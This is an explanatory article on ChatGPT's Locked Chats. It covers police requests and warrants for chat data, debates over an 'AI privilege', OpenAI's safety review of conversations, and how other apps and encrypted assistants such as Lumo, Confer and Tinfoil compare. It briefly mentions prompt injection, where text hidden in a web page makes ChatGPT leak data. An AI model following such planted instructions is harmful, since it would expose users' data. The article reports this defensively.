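Police can ask OpenAI for account details or conversations. OpenAI's policy, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a higher standard for conversations than for account details (OpenAI, 2025).

A subpoena can be enough to obtain an American user's name, email address or payment information. American police need a search warrant or its equivalent to get what the user wrote, what ChatGPT answered or any uploaded files. They must also identify the account and the period they want. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their accounts with OpenAI Ireland, which requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law. Police from other countries generally have to go through their governments.

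Investigators who need time to get a warrant can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days, and then for another 90. Deleting a chat or resetting the PIN after that request wouldn't remove the preserved copy. OpenAI may not tell the user about the request.

OpenAI normally tells users before it gives their data to a government. It makes exceptions when the law forbids notice and in some unusual situations, such as when a warning could put someone in danger. If a court has ordered secrecy for a limited time, OpenAI tells the user after that period ends.

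The PIN might slow down an officer searching a seized phone, but the officer doesn't need the PIN if a warrant requires OpenAI to provide the conversation.

#### How often police ask

OpenAI publishes the number of government requests every six months. The table combines its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations or files | Emergency requests |
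|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for conversations or files nearly doubled between the last two periods. The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew much more slowly, from 800 million in November 2025 to a little over 900 million in February 2026, so user growth probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

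OpenAI doesn't disclose data in response to every request. In the second half of 2025, it provided conversations or files in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. It provided account details in response to 146 of 224 requests. The headline figures for 2026 don't show how many requests led to disclosure.

The table leaves out American national security requests, which the government allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025.

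Police are extremely unlikely to obtain an ordinary user's chats in any given six months. They are much more likely to obtain the chats of someone they already suspect, and locking the chats does not reduce that likelihood.

#### A warrant that started with a prompt

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) called a 2025 warrant for one ChatGPT user's data a "reverse prompt warrant".

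With a reverse prompt warrant, police ask OpenAI whose account a particular prompt came from, whereas with an ordinary warrant they ask for the chats of someone they have already identified. For example, if a suspect had shown someone an unusual poem by ChatGPT, police could try to identify the suspect by asking OpenAI who had requested it.

The 2025 warrant was limited to one user. Stanford CIS was concerned that prosecutors might look for a judge willing to approve a broader one. If police asked who had typed a common question, such as how long a certain poison takes to work, OpenAI might have to search everyone's conversations, and the results could include novelists and worried parents.

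Stanford CIS also asked whether OpenAI could search for a particular prompt, and how far back. OpenAI's current policy requires police to identify the account they want, which should make broad searches harder to obtain. If OpenAI did have to search its records, nothing in its description of Locked Chats suggests that it would exclude locked conversations.

### Should chats with AI be privileged?

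Legal privilege lets people keep certain confidential conversations out of court, such as a client's conversation with a lawyer. Privilege gives stronger protection than a privacy objection. A judge can weigh privacy against the need for evidence and order safeguards, as happened with the 20 million chats, but the other side usually can't obtain a privileged conversation, however useful it would be.

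Telling ChatGPT about a legal problem doesn't make the conversation privileged the way telling a lawyer might. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warned in August that chats about legal worries, health and emotional problems can feel more private than they are. However, American courts also protect some material people prepare for a lawsuit, so someone who has used ChatGPT to get ready for a case should ask a lawyer before handing the conversation over.

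Stein's January ruling dealt with OpenAI's privacy objection to producing anonymised chats from millions of people. It didn't address one person's claim that a conversation was privileged, so it doesn't settle that question.

In June 2025, weeks after the preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a change in the law to create an "AI privilege" protecting people's chats, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman raises privacy concerns over judge's order* (2025). OpenAI has since compared conversations with AI to talks with doctors and lawyers.

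Comparing ChatGPT to a lawyer makes sense from the user's side. The law protects conversations with lawyers because people who fear exposure may hide facts and get worse advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether they have broken the law, or whether their drinking is dangerous, also gets a better answer by being honest. People who can't afford a lawyer may ask only ChatGPT.

The argument for a legal privilege is less convincing when it comes from OpenAI. A lawyer has a professional duty to keep a client's secrets and can lose their licence for breaking it. It would be odd for the law to treat conversations with ChatGPT as confidential while OpenAI remained free to train on them and let contractors read them. OpenAI also has an interest in a privilege, since it could have helped the company resist the publishers' demands.

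A privilege for chats would be easier to defend if it came with duties for the company. For example, lawmakers could protect chats about health or law only if the company agreed not to train on them and strictly limited who could read them. Like existing privileges, it would also need exceptions for people who use the conversation to plan a crime.

Locking a chat might help show that the user wanted to keep it private. But the lock hides the conversation from people nearby, not from OpenAI, so it would be weak evidence that the conversation was confidential.

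### OpenAI's own safety checks

OpenAI also looks for dangerous conversations itself and reports some of what it finds. Locking a chat doesn't override the company's safety requirements, so OpenAI probably checks locked chats the same way it checks others.

The largest known category of reports concerns child sexual abuse. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes them to police. That is about 160 times the number of government requests OpenAI received in that period, excluding national security requests.

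OpenAI's November 2025 post about The Times described how it would handle other dangers as part of a longer-term plan for more private conversations. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse or critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats, could reach a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The post doesn't explain when reviewers would contact the police.

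Police can also ask OpenAI for data without a warrant in an emergency. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure if the company believes it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. The officer has to explain the danger, why there isn't time to get a warrant and how the data would help. OpenAI appears to apply this policy narrowly, as it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

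#### The case for checking locked chats

Someone planning to hurt people may tell only ChatGPT. If OpenAI notices in time, it may be able to prevent a death. If OpenAI didn't check locked chats, that person could easily avoid detection, since anyone can lock a chat for free in a few seconds.

The same argument applies to child abuse. A parent who locks a chat to hide it from their children has a good reason, but an abuser could use the same lock. OpenAI can't tell the two apart without checking the conversation.

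#### The privacy objection

The main difficulty is that real threats are rare, so even an accurate system will flag many innocent people. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning serious violence, and an automated system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. At these invented rates, the system would flag about 1,200 dangerous people and 1.2 million harmless ones.

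Human reviewers could clear most of the harmless people before anyone called the police, but they would have to read private conversations to do it. Some of these would belong to people writing thrillers, and others to people frightened by violent thoughts they had no wish to act on. If those people knew a stranger might read their chats, they might stop asking for help.

A mistaken referral to police could do more damage. Officers who arrive expecting violence may hurt someone who was only in distress. A teenager who has locked a chat about a violent parent could be in danger if an officer contacted the family without understanding the situation.

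The privacy of a chat therefore depends heavily on how certain OpenAI must be of a threat before a person reads the chat, and how much more certain before the company contacts the police. OpenAI's headline transparency figures cover government requests and child-safety reports, but not how many conversations its safety reviewers read or how many of those were harmless. Those numbers would help show whether the checks catch enough real threats to justify the intrusion.

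## How other private modes, locks and encrypted assistants compare

Temporary Chat leaves less data with OpenAI than a locked chat does, but the user can't reopen the conversation later. To hide a saved conversation from OpenAI as well as family, someone would need an assistant built around encryption.

### Other options inside ChatGPT

The table compares a locked chat with the alternatives on a personal account.

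| | Is it saved? | Can someone using the open account see it? | Does ChatGPT remember it? | Can OpenAI train on it? | How long does OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked chat | Yes | Not without the PIN or device unlock | New messages, for other locked chats only | Yes, if the training setting is on | Until the owner deletes it |
| Temporary Chat | No, unless the user saves it | Only while it is open | No | No | Up to 30 days |
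| Archived chat | Yes | Yes, through settings | Existing memories stay | Yes, if the training setting is on | Until the owner deletes it |
| Deleted chat | No | No | Saved memories may stay | It may already have done so | Usually up to 30 days |
| Chat in a second account | Yes, in that account | Not if the second account is signed out | In that account only | Yes, if that account's setting is on | Until the owner deletes it |

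#### Temporary Chat

Temporary Chat suits a question the user won't need to return to. Once they leave the conversation, they can't reopen it from their history.

Since August, users have been able to choose whether a temporary chat draws on information ChatGPT already has about them. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* calls the options Personalized and Unpersonalized. A Personalized chat can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, but neither kind creates new memories. Users have to choose before sending the first message and can't change the setting afterwards.

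OpenAI gives conflicting descriptions of whether temporary chats are personalised by default. According to its August release notes, they are unpersonalised unless the user chooses otherwise, while the newer guide refers to turning personalisation off, so it's worth checking the menu each time. The release notes may also lag behind the product for some plans, since Notebookcheck found both options on a free German account on 29 August, when the notes listed only Plus, Pro and Business.

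The personalised option creates a small new risk on a borrowed phone. A friend could open a personalised temporary chat and ask what ChatGPT remembers about the owner, and the owner would find no record of it in the history.

OpenAI says that even in an unpersonalised chat, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations to respond more safely in rare, high-risk situations.

Once the user saves a temporary chat, OpenAI may train on it if the training setting is on, and ChatGPT may put files uploaded to the chat in Library or Space. Someone who saves a temporary chat about a sexual health test to keep the clinic's advice would put the whole conversation in the sidebar. Copying the advice into a locked chat would be more private.

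A temporary chat is less likely than a locked chat to still exist when someone seeks it in a legal case. OpenAI keeps a locked chat for as long as the user does, so a lawyer could ask for it three years later. OpenAI would normally have deleted a temporary chat long before then, although the 2025 preservation order showed that a court can interrupt the deletion.

Temporary chats protect employees less, because eligible Enterprise employers can obtain them through the Compliance Platform for 30 days, even if the workspace has a different retention period. A temporary chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular task, can send information to another company, which may keep it for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

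#### Archiving and deleting

Archiving is for tidying the sidebar, and undoing it doesn't require a code. According to OpenAI, anyone using the open account can return an archived conversation to the history by going to Settings > Data controls and selecting "Manage" beside "Archived Chats".

Archiving a chat also keeps any information ChatGPT took from a connected app. If ChatGPT read the user's emails to answer a question about a redundancy offer, the details stay with the archived chat even after the user disconnects the email account. Deleting the chat removes them, subject to OpenAI's usual exceptions.

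Deletion is the better choice for a conversation the user no longer needs. Once OpenAI has finished deleting a chat, usually all that remains is what ChatGPT or other people have already saved from it.

#### A second account

A second account, which is free to create, keeps more separate than a lock does. It has its own chats, files, memory and settings, so something the owner told ChatGPT in the second account can't come up in a regular chat in the first.

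The owner needs to sign out of the private account after using it, because someone who borrows the phone could switch to it. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, the phone may also show notifications from both accounts, and tapping one from the private account switches to that account and opens the related content.

Signing out of the private account removes it from the switcher, so a borrower is less likely to notice it than the "Locked chats" project, which may stay visible in the sidebar. A saved password could still let the borrower sign in.

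A second account works best for new conversations, because OpenAI doesn't let users move chats between accounts. Users can export their conversations and upload the file to a new chat in the other account, where ChatGPT can refer to it, but this doesn't recreate the old chats. The originals also stay in the first account until the owner deletes them.

The training setting doesn't carry over to the new account either. Unless the user turns training off there too, OpenAI may train on the conversations they most wanted to keep private.

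Despite having a similar name to Locked Chats, Lockdown Mode is meant to reduce the risk that malicious instructions, such as text hidden in a web page, will cause ChatGPT to leak data.

### Locks in other apps

WhatsApp's Chat Lock looks most like OpenAI's feature. It moves a conversation into a separate folder and hides the message text in notifications. By default, the phone's unlock method opens the folder, so a partner who knows the passcode can get in.

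WhatsApp users can close that gap with a secret code that differs from the phone's passcode. They can also hide the folder, which then appears only when someone types the code into the search bar. OpenAI's overview describes nothing similar, though a hidden folder would help people who can't safely admit that they have locked chats.

WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end whether or not the user locks them, so WhatsApp can't read them. The lock keeps out people who pick up the phone. Someone who forgets the secret code has to clear their locked chats to set a new one, much as in ChatGPT. But the other person in each WhatsApp conversation still has a copy, whereas normally only OpenAI has another copy of a ChatGPT conversation.

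When someone locks a note in Apple Notes with a password, the app turns that password into a key and encrypts the note with it, so Apple can't read the text. The title stays visible in the list of notes, so a title like "Questions for the divorce lawyer" would reveal what the note is about. Users can also lock notes with the phone's passcode, which is easier to remember, but anyone who knows the passcode can then open them.

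If a user forgets a separate Notes password, Apple can't recover it. The user can set a new password for future notes, but the old notes stay locked under the old one, and anyone who later finds that password can still open them. This is close to the compromise suggested earlier for ChatGPT, in which the old PIN would restore chats after a reset. It shows that a reset can keep a snooper out without destroying anything.

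Google Photos' Locked Folder, which McNeal compared to Locked Chats, hides pictures from the main gallery and from search. It uses the phone's screen lock instead of a separate code, so it offers little protection from a partner who knows the phone's passcode. Pictures in the folder stay on the phone unless the owner turns on backup. Without a backup, they are lost if the owner uninstalls the app or erases the phone after forgetting its passcode. Backup prevents that loss but gives Google a copy that isn't end-to-end encrypted.

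#### Why a four-digit PIN makes a poor key

Using the account PIN as an encryption key would not by itself make Locked Chats as secure as a well-protected Apple note. An app can limit PIN guesses on its own screen, but an attacker who has copied the encrypted data can guess without that limit on another computer, where a program could quickly try every four-digit PIN.

The two usual solutions are a long password, which people find annoying to type every time they open a chat, and tamper-resistant hardware that holds the encryption key and stops releasing it after too many wrong guesses. Modern phones protect their storage with such hardware, and WhatsApp uses a similar system for encrypted backups.

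### Why a chatbot is harder to encrypt than a messenger

WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but ChatGPT has to read a message to answer it. If a woman asked ChatGPT about a lump in her breast and only her phone had the key to decrypt her message, ChatGPT would receive text it couldn't read.

She could avoid the problem by running a model on her own computer. But a home computer can't run the largest models, and the leading companies don't offer their best ones for download. Cryptographers can also compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but their methods are still far too slow for a large chatbot.

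Companies that offer a powerful assistant on their own servers have two practical ways to limit what they can read. They can encrypt saved conversations with a key that the user holds, and they can run the model inside hardware that they can't look into.

### Encrypting the saved history

Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, designed its assistant Lumo around the first method.

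Suppose Ana asks Lumo about the lump. Her device encrypts the question before sending it, and Proton's server decrypts it so that the model can read and answer it. Lumo then saves the conversation, encrypted so that only Ana's key can decrypt it, and Proton promises not to keep a readable log. When Ana opens the conversation the next day, her device decrypts it. If she asks a follow-up question, her device sends the earlier messages to the model again as context.

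Proton doesn't have the key to users' old conversations, so a thief who copied its database would get scrambled text, and a court couldn't make Proton decrypt it. ChatGPT offers neither protection, even with the PIN.

The protection is weakest while the model is answering. Proton controls the server that reads the question, so Ana has to trust its promise not to record what she writes. She also has to trust that the app Proton sends her handles her key as Proton claims. A court might be able to order Proton to record future conversations, even if it couldn't obtain the old ones.

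Encryption is also a technical reason why forgetting a password can mean losing data. Proton can help someone back into their account but can't decrypt what they saved there, so it lets users set up a recovery phrase or file in advance. OpenAI has no such technical limit with locked chats.

### Running the model in sealed hardware

The second method, called confidential computing, tries to protect the conversation while the model is reading it. It works roughly like this:

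1. The company runs the model on a chip with an isolated area. The chip encrypts the memory there, so the company's administrators can't read it even though they operate the machine.
2. When the software starts, the chip calculates a "fingerprint" of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer put there. This signed statement is called an attestation.
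4. The user's app checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the company has published for outsiders to inspect.
5. If both checks succeed, the app encrypts the message so that only the software in the isolated area can decrypt it. The model reads it there, and the software encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The checks in steps 2 to 4 make this stronger than an ordinary promise. If the company secretly added a program to copy people's messages, the fingerprint would change and the app could refuse to connect.

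Confer, an assistant from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, combines both methods. It runs the model in sealed hardware and encrypts saved chats with a key based on the user's passkey. This is meant to prevent the company from reading a conversation while the model is answering or afterwards.

Tinfoil sells a similar assistant for $20 a month. It publishes its source code, runs its models on Nvidia chips with confidential computing, and lets users check the attestation in their browser. The software company Red Hat is working with Tinfoil's developer community on an openly developed system that other businesses could use, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025).

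Larger companies use sealed hardware too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running such systems.

#### What users still have to trust

The same essay argues that sealed hardware doesn't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption between two people, because users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the outside companies that carry the data, and whatever system checks conversations for abuse.

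The manufacturer matters most because the whole arrangement depends on its signature. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD chips. Someone with those keys could fake an attestation and make an ordinary computer look sealed. The attack requires physical access to a machine, which rules out remote attackers but not the company that owns the data centre.

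The attestation also proves only which program is running, so somebody still has to read the published code and confirm that it doesn't leak anything. Few people will do this, so most users rely on independent experts having done it, and on their app correctly checking that the running program matches the published code.

For most people, these are much smaller risks than leaving a readable copy on a company's server for years. A dishonest employee at an ordinary chatbot company may need only the right permissions to read a conversation, but with sealed hardware they would have to break the chip's protections or get altered software past anyone checking it.

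Encryption does not stop a brother who picks up an unlocked phone with the assistant open, because the app has already decrypted the conversation for its owner to read. Someone who wants to keep conversations private from both a brother and the company needs both encryption and a lock.

### What OpenAI has said about encrypting chats

Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was considering encryption for ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats. These would be the easiest to encrypt because ChatGPT doesn't have to save them to the user's history or use them in later chats.

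In November 2025, during its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI said its long-term plans included "client-side encryption" for messages with ChatGPT, meaning encryption on the user's device. It said this would help make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, but didn't give a date.

OpenAI has also been hiring for this work. Its undated job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, describes a team whose mission is to keep users' private data private "even from OpenAI". The team's tools include end-to-end encryption and sealed hardware, and its work covers ChatGPT, future consumer devices and the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI intends to build such features for ordinary users, but companies often delay or drop projects they have hired for.

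The products OpenAI has announced in 2026 are for businesses. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 19 August 2026) concerns API customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't keep after processing them. It previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems check for misuse across several conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Customers can store the content themselves, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

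On 25 November, Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which runs OpenAI's models in sealed hardware. It is part of Private Intelligence, a programme OpenAI introduced at its developer conference on 29 September (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). The product is in alpha, an early test stage, and OpenAI hasn't published a price (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026). The company also hasn't named the customers or set a launch date (IT之家, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, 2026).

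Shekar, an OpenAI employee who leads the project according to Faisal, called the test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone" and said that OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity. For now, people with personal ChatGPT accounts can hide a conversation with a PIN but can't encrypt it so that OpenAI can't read it.

Anthropic has also started with businesses. In September it announced a system that stores a company's data in the company's own cloud account, encrypted with the company's own keys, 凤凰网 reports. Automated monitoring sends any warnings directly to the customer, without Anthropic's staff reading the conversations.

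#### Why businesses may get encryption first

OpenAI would lose less by encrypting business conversations than personal ones because, as Faisal points out, it already doesn't train on business conversations by default. If it encrypted conversations on personal accounts in a way it couldn't undo, it would lose many of the conversations it uses to improve ChatGPT.

Safety checks are also easier to arrange for a business. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem the system has found, while the customer sees the full alert and can investigate. If an employee of a chemical company asks how to make a nerve agent, the company's security team can find out whether this was legitimate research.

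A personal account has no security team to receive alerts, so an alert about an attack being planned in an encrypted chat could go to the attacker. OpenAI would have to act on the alert's category and severity alone, or ask the user who may be planning the attack to share the conversation.

This would make false alarms harder to correct, because OpenAI's reviewers couldn't clear harmless people by reading their chats. A thriller writer might lose their account over a scene about a poisoning. But no stranger would read the chats of the writer or anyone else flagged by mistake.

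Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that safety and privacy needn't conflict in this way. Tetali says encryption, sealed hardware and attestation can give strong guarantees about who reads users' data while still supporting effective safeguards. This is convincing for detection, since software on sealed hardware can examine a message without showing it to anyone, but less so for the decision that follows, because a human reviewer often needs the context to tell a threat from a story.

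OpenAI already makes one exception to its promise that staff won't see customers' content. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. An encrypted version of ChatGPT for the public would probably need the same exception, and governments might ask for others.

### Who each option keeps out

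We assume in the table that the other person doesn't know the account PIN or any separate password, and that the encrypted services work as their makers describe.

| Option | Keeps out | Doesn't keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Locked chat in ChatGPT | Someone who watches the screen or borrows the unlocked phone | OpenAI, courts, and possibly a partner who knows the phone's passcode |
| Temporary Chat, once closed | Anyone looking through the history | OpenAI, for up to 30 days, and some employers |
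| Archived chat | Someone glancing at the sidebar | Anyone who opens the settings, OpenAI and courts |
| Deleted chat | Anyone using the account and, once deletion is complete, usually OpenAI and courts | Anyone who already has a copy |
| Second ChatGPT account, signed out | Someone using the first account | OpenAI, courts, and anyone who can sign in to the second account |
| WhatsApp chat in a hidden folder with a secret code | A partner who knows the phone's passcode, and WhatsApp | The other person in the conversation |
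| Apple note locked with its own password | A partner who knows the phone's passcode, and Apple | Someone reading the note's title |
| Google Photos' Locked Folder | Someone who borrows the unlocked phone | A partner who knows the phone's passcode, and Google if backup is on |
| Lumo | A thief or court that obtains Proton's saved conversations | Proton while the model is answering, if it breaks its promise, and someone using the open app |
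| Confer or Tinfoil | The company running the assistant | Someone using the open app, or an attacker who defeats the hardware |
| OpenAI's Private Inference, in testing | OpenAI's staff | The business that controls the account |
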